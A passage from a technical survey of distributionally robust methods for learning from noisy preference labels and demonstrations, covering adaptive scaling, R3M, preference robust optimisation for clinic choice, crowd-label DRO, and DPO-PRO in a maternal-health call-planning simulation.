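The formula comes from a KL worst case with only two outcomes. For each comparison, an adversary chooses the probability that the model's loss is -m rather than zero, with a penalty on the KL divergence of that choice from an even split. With a penalty coefficient of 1 and no other limit, the result is the ordinary log loss minus log 2. Hong and colleagues also cap this divergence at rho, and tau is the penalty coefficient that enforces the cap. Unlike the adversary in KLDPO, this one never moves weight between comparisons.

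At the best tau, the derivative of the loss with respect to tau is zero, which means the divergence between the scaled prediction and an even split equals rho. With rho at 0.1, this happens when tau is about 1.06 times the size of the margin, and the model's scaled prediction is then 72% for the clip it favours. In practice, the algorithm starts tau at 1 and takes a few steps of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, while keeping tau within its limits.

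This makes the reward gap depend sharply on how one-sided the preference is. If 70% of labels favour a clip, tau goes to its lower limit, and if 75% do, it goes to its upper limit. With limits of 0.1 and 4, the best reward gaps are 0.08 and 4.39, whereas ordinary training would give 0.85 and 1.10.

The best scale depends on the size of the margin, not its sign, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction gets the same scale as one that matches it equally strongly. The method therefore guards against misjudging the strength of a preference but cannot detect a wrong label. Hong and colleagues call its purpose "orthogonal" to distributional robustness.

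Wrong labels can do more damage with adaptive scaling than in ordinary training. Suppose that 80% of people prefer one clip to another, and a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the preferred clip's share of the labels to 68%. In ordinary training, the flips reduce the reward gap from 1.39 to 0.75. With adaptive scaling and the settings above, they reduce it from 5.55 to 0.08, because they push the preference below the threshold.

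The control experiments used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. The labels came from the true reward with no errors added. The table shows the return when the researchers chose settings by the true return and when they chose them by how accurately the reward model predicted labels.

| Robot | Ordinary, chosen by return | Adaptive, chosen by return | Ordinary, chosen by accuracy | Adaptive, chosen by accuracy |
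|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

Adaptive scaling did better throughout, and it lost less performance when the reward model was chosen by accuracy. On Hopper, the two reward models chosen this way predicted 93.2% and 93.3% of labels correctly, yet one led to a return about 50% higher than the other. The size of the reward gaps evidently affects a robot's training in ways that accuracy does not measure. The adaptive method also had two extra settings to tune, which allowed up to six times as many combinations on HalfCheetah and Ant, so some of its advantage may come from a wider search.

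### Correcting a few comparisons

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, do aim at wrong labels. They assume that most labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a few are off by an arbitrary amount. Their method, R3M, adds a correction delta to the margin of each comparison and minimises

l(m + delta) + lambda × |delta|.

The absolute value makes most corrections exactly zero, as in the LASSO. For a given margin, the best correction is

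delta = max(0, log(1/lambda - 1) - m).

This raises the margin until the label's pull on the model falls to lambda. R3M therefore caps each label's pull at lambda and makes no correction if the pull is already below that. With lambda at 0.3, only the fourth comparison in the running example gets a correction, of 2.70. With lambda at 0.1, the second and third comparisons also get corrections, although the model's rankings match their labels.

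The next table shows how strongly each comparison affects its own margin. The adaptive method uses a rho of 0.1, and the favourable form uses a temperature of 1.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fourth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 62% |
| Adaptive scaling | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 46% |
| R3M, lambda 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 36% |
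| KL favourable form | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 22% |

R3M is close to the favourable form of DRO because it also selects the version of the data that is easiest to fit. For a linear reward, the same loss can be derived from a favourable Wasserstein penalty that lets features move but keeps labels fixed, where lambda is the penalty for changing the margin by one unit.

The two methods differ mainly in how they treat labels that strongly disagree with the model. If the fourth margin fell to -5, its influence would stay at 0.30 under R3M but drop to about 0.01 under the KL favourable form. Under R3M, a wrong label therefore keeps some influence, but a correct label on a hard pair can still change the model. R3M's objective is also convex for a linear reward, so training cannot get stuck at a poor solution.

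Like the favourable form, R3M strengthens the majority's preference. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of labels favour A. R3M with lambda at 0.3 then fits a probability of 0.895, which is close to the true value only because lambda happens to suit this flip rate.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward with the trimming version of the favourable form, then passes the result to a robust method for training the policy. Bukharin and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models by dropping the training comparisons that a first DPO model fitted badly and training again. On summaries, this filter beat the starting model in 62.6% of comparisons, R3M in 62.1% and DPO in 57.7%. On dialogue, the filter won 55.1%, R3M 64.1% and DPO 59.9%. Filtering took twice as much computation as R3M.

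The theoretical guarantee for R3M is weaker than it appears. It bounds the squared error in the reward by a term proportional to s/n, where s is the number of wrong labels and n the number of comparisons, plus the usual finite-sample error. The first term vanishes only if the share of wrong labels shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, so it remains when annotators make mistakes at a constant rate. The theorem also sets the penalty on corrections so high that it always outweighs the improvement in fit. Every correction is therefore zero, and the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training with the same limit on the rewards.

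### R3M in simulated control

Bukharin and colleagues trained the same three robots with three kinds of label noise, which came from a random teacher, a short-sighted teacher, and a teacher that reversed the labels on the comparisons with the largest difference in true reward. The third teacher reversed 4, 8 or 16 labels in a batch of 64 comparisons. The table gives the return as a share of the robot's return when trained on the true reward.

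| Noise | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R3M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, highest noise | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Short-sighted teacher, middle setting | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Clearest pairs reversed, lowest rate | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Clearest pairs reversed, middle rate | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Clearest pairs reversed, highest rate | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

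R3M had a higher average than ordinary training in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot and noise. This consistency is more persuasive than any single result, because the ten runs in each average often varied by more than the gain. On HalfCheetah with the noisiest random teacher, for example, the standard deviation was 0.31 for ordinary training and 0.12 for R3M.

Reversing the clearest quarter of the labels made both methods fail, so capping each label's influence did not protect the robot when many obvious pairs were mislabelled. The short-sighted teacher also breaks R3M's assumption that errors are few and isolated, but R3M still helped a little.

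In the control tests, Bukharin and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training on the log loss. They also chose the settings using the true return, which a developer with only noisy labels could not see.

### Learning from demonstrations

A robot can also learn by watching an expert. Imitation learning copies the expert's behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain it. The noise in this data may come from clumsy actions, lapses of attention or demonstrators who are not very good at the task, rather than from reversed labels.

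Mohammad Ali Bashiri, Brian Ziebart and Xinhua Zhang applied DRO to learning from demonstrations in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2021). Their ambiguity set contains ways of behaving whose average features, such as how often a car keeps to the right-hand lane, match those of the demonstrations. The learner picks the policy that does best against the worst demonstrator in this set. The set is a moment set like those in the earliest work on DRO, and Bashiri and colleagues connect it to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that chooses the most random behaviour consistent with the data.

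The method avoids drawing strong conclusions from individual actions, because many ways of driving have the same averages. But it assumes the averages are correct. If good drivers keep right 95% of the time and careless demonstrations lower the average to 80%, every demonstrator in the set keeps right 80% of the time.

In *Distributionally Robust Behavioral Cloning for Robust Imitation Learning* (2023), Kishan Panaganti and colleagues consider a robot whose physics change after training, perhaps because a part becomes heavier. Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. Their ambiguity set contains distributions of situations close to the one the expert met, because a change in physics would change how often the robot meets each situation. The model still learns to copy the expert's actions. The worst-case distribution gives more weight to situations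 where the model predicts the expert's action badly, so it could give a faulty action in the demonstrations more influence.

In 2014 Jiangchuan Zheng, Siyuan Liu and Lionel Ni proposed an inverse reinforcement learning method that is closer to R3M. It gives every demonstrated action a hidden variable for its reliability and assumes that only a few actions are unreliable. The variable has a Laplace distribution, which corresponds to the absolute-value penalty in R3M. The method estimates which actions to discount and has no ambiguity set.

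### Noisy preferences without DRO

Recent robotics research mostly deals with noisy preferences by changing the reward model or grouping the annotators. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward models, called experts, that share part of one network. Another part of the network sets each expert's weight for each clip. Annotators who care about different things, such as stability and speed, can then influence different experts instead of giving a single model conflicting labels.

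They used labels from 100 crowd workers on simulated walking and running tasks, then reversed up to 30% of the labels that were not ties, adding to any errors the workers had already made. The single model in the table is the same network with one expert. *RIME*'s filter drops suspicious labels and temporarily reverses the most suspicious ones.

| Method | Score, no added flips | Score, 30% added flips | Share kept |
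|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | 88% |
| Single model | 77.4 | 57.0 | 74% |
| *RIME*'s filter | 67.3 | 59.8 | 89% |

Extra experts clearly made the network more resistant to flipped labels. The filter kept the same share of its score, but started from a lower score because it used a simpler reward model that scores each step separately. Yuan and colleagues suggest combining the filter with the stronger network, which might do better than either alone. On three of five robot-arm tasks, the simple model did worse with the filter than without it. They attribute this to the filter removing useful comparisons that looked doubtful.

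Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a safety limit from comparisons. Their model estimates the cost of a stretch of behaviour, and the robot must keep its expected cost below a threshold. They found that the ordinary Bradley-Terry approach underestimates rare accidents with very high costs, so they train the model to put the cost of unsafe behaviour well above the threshold. With clean labels on a navigation task with a true limit of 20, their robot's average cost was 18.5, compared with 27.0 for one trained with the ordinary approach.

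Li and colleagues then added label noise and measured the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true cost distributions, where lower is better. On the navigation task, their method scored 16.8 with clean labels and 36.8 with 10% noise, compared with 42.7 and 60.1 for the other method. At 30% noise it no longer had an advantage, scoring 82.8 against 79.6. On a driving task, the two methods were similar at every noise level. They did not report whether robots trained on the noisy labels stayed within the true limit, and they acknowledge that their framework assumes noise-free feedback.

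*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups users with similar tastes and learns one reward for each group. The algorithm assigns each user to the reward that best explains all of that user's labels, retrains the rewards, and repeats. Because it records who gave each label, it can distinguish a minority taste from occasional mistakes. Pooling the labels within a group also averages out some of the mistakes.

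In one study, 30 simulated users each marked 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. Policies for two, three or five groups generally served users, including the worst-off 30%, better than one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This largely held when errors adapted from *B-Pref* altered 16% or 28% of the labels. However, the study did not test real users. The developer also has to choose the number of groups, so a small minority may still end up in a group that does not suit it.

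### A worst case over predicted outcomes

*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses DRO in a navigation system. The "preferences" in the title are attitudes to risk, and the system uses no human labels. For each possible action, a network predicts 64 evenly spaced points of the distribution of future returns. Before acting, the system applies a KL worst case to these points, which gives more weight to low returns, and picks the action with the highest resulting value.

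For a small radius, the worst case again amounts to a penalty on spread. The researchers used a radius of 0.005 for a simulated boat, which makes the value of an action roughly its mean return minus a tenth of the standard deviation. An action with a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 is worth 9.8, and one with a mean of 10.3 and a standard deviation of 8 is worth 9.5, so the boat takes the first, which is safer.

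In the hardest boat test, using the worst case instead of the mean of the same network's predictions raised the success rate from 82.7% to 86.7%. For an indoor drone, with a much smaller radius, the rate rose only from 84.0% to 84.3%. Most of the improvement over earlier systems came from how Zhang and colleagues trained the network. The method guards against bad outcomes but not against bad labels. If a network had learned its predictions from a wrong reward, all 64 points could be wrong in the same direction, and reweighting them would not correct the error.

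### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows that DRO helps a robot learn from wrong preference labels. Adaptive scaling comes from DRO, but its control tests used correct labels. R3M has the best evidence under label noise. It resembles the favourable form, which gives some reason to expect that form to work too, but this is a guess because nobody has compared the two directly.

A useful test would train the same robots with the same simulated teachers and compare R3M with a KL worst case, the favourable form, rDPO, a filter such as *RIME*'s, and ordinary training with well-tuned regularisation. Each method should get the same number of trials, and researchers should choose settings using only the noisy labels and use the true return only for the final score. The worst-case method would probably do badly with the mistaken teacher, because errors on obvious pairs produce the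 largest losses.

The test should also include a minority of teachers with a different true reward, because the worst-case form is meant to protect such groups. Researchers could measure the return under the majority's reward and under the minority's. This is hard to do with language models, but in a simulator both rewards are known exactly.

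## Choice surveys, operations planning, crowd labels and public health

Outside a simulator, nobody can directly observe a person's true reward. Operations researchers, who plan things like investments and hospital capacity, faced this problem well before anyone trained a language model on preferences, because they often have to choose for someone who has answered only a few questions about what she wants.

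### Choosing for the worst utility function

In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* (2015), Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage keep every utility function (the field's name for a reward) that fits a person's answers, such as which of two lotteries she would take, and general traits such as risk aversion. They then choose the option that does best under the least favourable of these functions, an approach called preference robust optimisation. Its ambiguity set contains utility functions instead of distributions, which makes it similar to the worst-case reward methods for language models.

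Each answer shrinks the set of possible utility functions. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that if someone prefers A to B, her utility function must give A at least as much expected utility as B. This constraint is a linear inequality, so the functions that satisfy all her answers form a convex set.

Suppose a planner must pick one of three clinics for a patient, each scored out of ten for quality of care and for speed. Clinic A scores 9 for quality and 2 for speed, clinic B scores 6 for both, and clinic C scores 2 for quality and 9 for speed. The patient's utility is w × quality + (1 - w) × speed, and the planner doesn't know w. He asks whether she would give up 0.2 points of speed for 0.8 points of quality, and she should say yes if w is at least 0.2. He then asks whether she would give up 0.4 points of speed for 0.6 of quality, 0.6 for 0.4, and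 0.8 for 0.2, to test whether w is at least 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Her true w is 0.5. If she makes no mistakes, she accepts the first two trades and refuses the others, so the planner can infer that w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Clinic B is worth 6 whatever w is, while A and C could each be worth as little as 4.8, so the planner picks B.

If she accepts the third trade by mistake, w seems to be between 0.6 and 0.8. Clinic A then appears to guarantee 6.2, so the planner picks it, although it is worth only 5.5 to her. If her only mistake is accepting the fourth trade, w must be both at most 0.6 and at least 0.8, so no utility function fits and the method cannot recommend anything.

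Responses to a long survey almost always include a mistake. Someone who errs on one question in ten has a 35% chance of answering ten questions all correctly, and a 0.003% chance for a hundred questions.

### Allowing for wrong answers

*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), by Phebe Vayanos and colleagues, develops a method that tolerates some inconsistency. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an experiment with online workers on how to prioritise COVID-19 patients, and calls the limit on this inconsistency Gamma. One way to apply such a limit is to add up the utility that the person's choices would lose her under each w, and keep every w for which the total is no more than Gamma.

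In *Learning Preferences Under Noise and Loss Aversion*, Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) use integer optimisation to handle human inconsistency. With integer variables, a planner can mark each answer as right or wrong and limit the number marked wrong. The next table shows both kinds of limit applied to the clinics.

| Mistake | Allowance | Possible values of w | Clinic chosen | Apparent guarantee | True utility |
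|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.4 to 0.6 | B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Third answer | None | 0.6 to 0.8 | A | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Third answer | Gamma of 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fourth answer | None | None | None | | |
| Fourth answer | Gamma of 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | A | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Fourth answer | Gamma of 0.3 | 0.5 to 0.9 | B | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Fourth answer | One wrong answer | 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.8 to 1 | B | 6.0 | 6.0 |

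When the fourth answer is wrong, a Gamma of 0.2 is just large enough for some utility function to fit, but using that value leads to the wrong clinic. A planner therefore can't rely on raising Gamma until the contradiction disappears. Limiting the number of wrong answers works here, but it splits the set of utility functions in two, because either the third or the fourth answer could be the mistake. The set is no longer convex, which makes large problems harder to solve.

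Without the allowance Gamma, a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true preferences. With Gamma, the influence of a wrong answer is closer to that of a wrong label under the log loss, because the utility lost by a choice is max(0, -m), where m is the margin.

Vayanos and colleagues also choose which questions to ask, based on how much they improve the worst case. In one set of tests, the recommended option's worst-case utility, on a normalised scale, was 0.62 after one question and 0.91 after ten, compared with 0.05 and 0.54 for random questions. Its worst true rank after ten questions was 13.9, compared with 25.4 for random ones. An option with a high guaranteed utility can therefore still rank some way below the person's favourite.

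Some people give inconsistent answers because their preferences waver. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) uses a form of DRO that treats the utility function itself as random and takes the worst case over its possible distributions. Suppose the patient's w is 0.8 on some days and 0.2 on others, and the planner knows only that it is 0.8 on 40% to 60% of days. Clinic A is then worth at least 5.1 on average. If the planner assumed her worse mood every day, he would value it at 3.4.

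### Inferring an objective from decisions

People also reveal preferences through what they do. In inverse optimisation, an observer looks for an objective that explains someone's observed decisions. A transport planner might do this with commuters' routes.

*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) proposes the suboptimality loss as a measure of fit. This loss is the value of the observed decision under a candidate objective, minus the lowest value that any available decision achieves under the same objective.

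Suppose a commuter can pay 4 dollars for a 20-minute journey, pay 2 dollars for a 30-minute one, or walk for 45 minutes. She takes the second. If she values a minute at 15 cents, the three options cost 7.00, 6.50 and 6.75 dollars including her time, so her choice is the best and the loss is zero. If she values a minute at 30 cents, they cost 10.00, 11.00 and 13.50 dollars, so the loss is the 1.00 dollar she would have saved by taking the first. The loss is zero for any value between 13.3 and 20 cents a minute.

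With two options, this loss is again max(0, -m). An objective that gives every option the same value has zero loss on any data, so the observer has to exclude it.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider three reasons why no objective might fit perfectly: the observer may be searching among the wrong kinds of objective, the measurements may be noisy, or the person may settle for a decision that is good enough. The last two can look identical in the data but call for different predictions, because the observer wants to filter out measurement noise but predict the person's imperfect choices.

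To avoid overfitting, they put a Wasserstein set around the observed pairs of situations and decisions and minimise the worst-case loss over that set. Their guarantee requires the set's radius to be at least the sum of two terms. The first is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the noisy and clean distributions, and it does not shrink with more data. The second accounts for the limited sample and shrinks very slowly, as in robust logistic regression.

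Here the worst-case form deals with errors already in the data, a use that Blanchet and colleagues argue against. The guarantee holds because the set of distributions is large enough to contain the clean one. For preference labels, if reversing a label counts as a distance of 1, a flip rate of 0.1 adds at most 0.1 to the set's radius. But the observer must know an upper bound on the noise, and a set that wide also contains many distributions that clean data would never follow.

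In one experiment, the observer saw 20 baskets of goods chosen by a simulated shopper and tried to infer her preferences among ten products. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues chose the radius by cross-validation on the same 20 baskets, then tested the predictions on new, noise-free choices. Ordinary training uses the same loss with a radius of zero.

| Imperfection | Suboptimality, ordinary | Suboptimality, robust | Squared prediction error, ordinary | Squared prediction error, robust |
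|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly suboptimal choices | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Measurement noise | Unbounded | 0.040 | Unbounded | 0.24 |
| Wrong kind of objective | 0.62 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The gains are modest except with measurement noise, which can produce impossible records such as a negative quantity of a product. The ambiguity set includes only distributions over possible decisions, so it is empty if its radius is too small, just as no w fitted the patient's contradictory answers. The smallest radius that avoided this usually gave the best predictions. For the clinics, the smallest workable Gamma was too small because a single answer was badly wrong, whereas the shopper's records each had only a small error.

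With linear objectives and only ten observations, the robust method reduced suboptimality by 14% when each situation and decision was described by ten numbers, and by 13% when each was described by fifty. The robust problem becomes a linear program in this case, so it can be solved exactly. With quadratic objectives, like the shopper's, just calculating the worst case is NP-hard, even with one observation. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the worst case, which in their tests was often exact when the radius was not too large.

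### Weighing the labels of several annotators

Crowdsourcing platforms often collect labels from several people of varying skill. Suppose one annotator who errs 10% of the time chooses label A, and two who err 30% of the time choose B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives A a probability of 0.62, although the majority chose B. If the first annotator instead errs 20% of the time, the probability of A is only 0.42. Which label is more probable therefore depends on error rates that a developer must estimate from the same noisy labels.

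Guo, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization*, allow for mistakes in this estimate. For each item, they put a Wasserstein set around the estimated probabilities of the true label, given the item and the labels it received. With two possible labels, the set is an interval. If it allows a change of 0.1, the probability of A can range from 0.52 to 0.72. As with DPO-PRO, the best prediction under the log loss is 0.52, the value closest to an even split.

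Unlike DPO-PRO's interval, this interval stays just as wide when the votes are unanimous. A single vote from an annotator who errs 30% of the time gives a probability of 0.7, and the method uses 0.6 as its target.

For some other losses, including one minus the probability given to the true label, the best prediction is to treat the label as certain if its estimated probability exceeds 0.5 by at least the allowed change, and to predict 0.5 otherwise. Guo and colleagues turn this into a rule for assigning "pseudo-labels", in which an item gets one only if its most likely label is sufficiently more probable than the next. With an allowed change of 0.1, the ratio must be at least 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and A just passes with 1.65. The experiments do not quite match the theory because they train with the log loss, for which the best prediction under the same theorem is a softened probability unless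 the label is almost certain.

The full algorithm first trains two networks on majority votes. It then estimates the annotators' error rates from the items with the smallest losses, and combines these rates with each network's predictions to produce pseudo-labels for the other network. Each network then trains against the worst case around the pseudo-labels it receives. Like *DORO*, the algorithm discards doubtful items before this worst-case training.

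Guo and colleagues tested it on photographs, each with one label from a simulated annotator who erred 20%, 35% or 50% of the time. They also used four datasets with human labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its third column gives the best rival method's result on each dataset.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Best rival | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% errors | 80.9 | 85.4 | 88.1 |
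| CIFAR-10, 50% errors | 69.7 | 81.3 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% errors | 51.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% errors | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, human labels | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100N, human labels | 46.3 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| LabelMe, human labels | 79.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Animal-10N, human labels | 79.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 |

The method's lead is large with simulated label errors but about one percentage point or less with human errors. On LabelMe, it is well within the standard errors. On CIFAR-100 with 20% errors, the method beat a network trained on clean labels, which scored 58.8%, so its treatment of noise can't be the only reason it did well. Training two networks may have helped. The ambiguity set does seem to contribute, because accuracy fell when Guo and colleagues reduced its radius almost to zero.

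These results may not carry over to preferences. With ten or a hundred classes, the right label can still be the most common one when half the labels are wrong, but a pairwise comparison that is flipped half the time contains no information. The method also assumes that every item has one true label. An annotator who consistently prefers short answers would appear to have a high error rate, and the algorithm would discount her opinion.

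### Writing reward functions for a health programme

The nonprofit ARMMAN phones mothers in India with automated messages about preventive care. Health workers can also phone mothers themselves to keep them engaged, but they have time to call only a few. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* tests DPO-PRO on the problem of deciding whom to call.

A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function, a short formula that gives points for each mother's engagement and characteristics. A planning algorithm then estimates how much future reward a call to each mother would add, and each week it selects the 210 mothers out of 2,100 with the highest estimates. The whole test is a simulation in which mothers respond to calls with probabilities that the researchers estimated from a study ARMMAN conducted in 2022.

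To create the preference data, the researchers took 190 instructions and had a language model write 20 reward functions for each. They ran the planner on these functions and showed GPT-4o-mini the results for 50 pairs per instruction, broken down by age, income and education. It judged each pair ten times, and its votes became a soft label. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the 9,500 pairs. In the noisy version, they added noise of 0.3 to the soft labels, as in their UltraFeedback tests.

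GPT-4o-mini also evaluated the final results by comparing each trained model's policy with the policy from a reward function in the training data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the trained model's policy.

| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO did best with noise, but without noise it was almost 20 points behind DPO. A developer would need to be fairly sure the labels were poor before choosing it.

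More puzzlingly, noise improved both robust methods, DPO-PRO by nearly 29 points. Resistance to noise could explain a smaller loss, but not a gain. Noise of 0.3 turns even a unanimous preference into a soft label of 0.7, which DPO-PRO treats as almost a tie at the radius of 0.1 used here. It must therefore have learned very little from the noisy preferences. The model might have scored just as well before preference training, but the researchers do not report its win rate at that stage. They also give no error bars. With 100 test comparisons, for example, each figure would have a standard error of about five points.

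Another problem is that the middle column may be mislabelled. The paper's appendix describes Dr. DPO as minimising the largest expected loss over a KL set, and its formula lacks the two minus signs in Wu and colleagues' version. If the experiments followed the appendix, the results labelled Dr. DPO, both here and in the same paper's UltraFeedback tests, came from a method closer to KLDPO, which gives doubtful labels more weight. Those tests would then not show whether giving doubtful labels less weight works.

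The researchers also print two pairs of reward functions from the noisy version to show that DPO-PRO interprets instructions more cautiously. For an instruction to favour young and elderly mothers, plain DPO's function also gave points for low education and low income, neither of which the instruction mentioned. DPO-PRO's function left out income but kept education. For a request for midday calls, DPO-PRO's function counted only the slot starting at 12:30, while DPO's also included the late morning. Whether the narrower reading is better depends on what the health worker meant, and no health worker took part.

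When the same model is both annotator and judge, the evaluation misses any misunderstanding the model repeats in both roles. The added noise is also uniform, but a person's mistakes in predicting how a formula would affect 2,100 mothers probably would not be.

### From small problems to large networks

A planner choosing a clinic can solve the robust problem exactly and check the answer. The same is true of inverse optimisation with linear objectives, where the worst-case loss is an upper bound if the radius of the ambiguity set is large enough.

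Fewer of these guarantees hold for a neural network. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the measured worst-case loss and its expected value shrinks at the rate n^(-1/2), but their theorem takes the estimated label probabilities as given and doesn't show that they are close to the true ones. Another bound applies to the network with the lowest robust loss, which training may not find. In the ARMMAN task, the worst-case probability for each pair is still exact, but there is no guarantee about the reward functions that the trained model writes.

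The loss formulas are easy to apply in a new field, even where the theory behind them does not hold. Diffusion models, for example, generate images by removing noise step by step. In 2023 Bram Wallace and others adapted DPO to these models by replacing log-probabilities with errors in predicting the noise. A developer could apply the weights of KLDPO or Dr. DPO to the resulting losses without changing the formulas. However, each loss is computed from a randomly chosen step and a random draw of noise, so a large loss may reflect an unlucky draw instead of a doubtful label. The exponential weights would magnify that randomness. Averaging several draws for each comparison would reduce it but require more computation.

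Survey researchers can also go back to a respondent with another question. In the clinic example, repeating the third and fourth questions would probably expose the mistake, and the planner would then need a much smaller allowance. Developers who employ their own annotators can do the same. They could start with the comparisons whose weights differ most between the worst-case and favourable forms, because the choice of method matters most for those labels.
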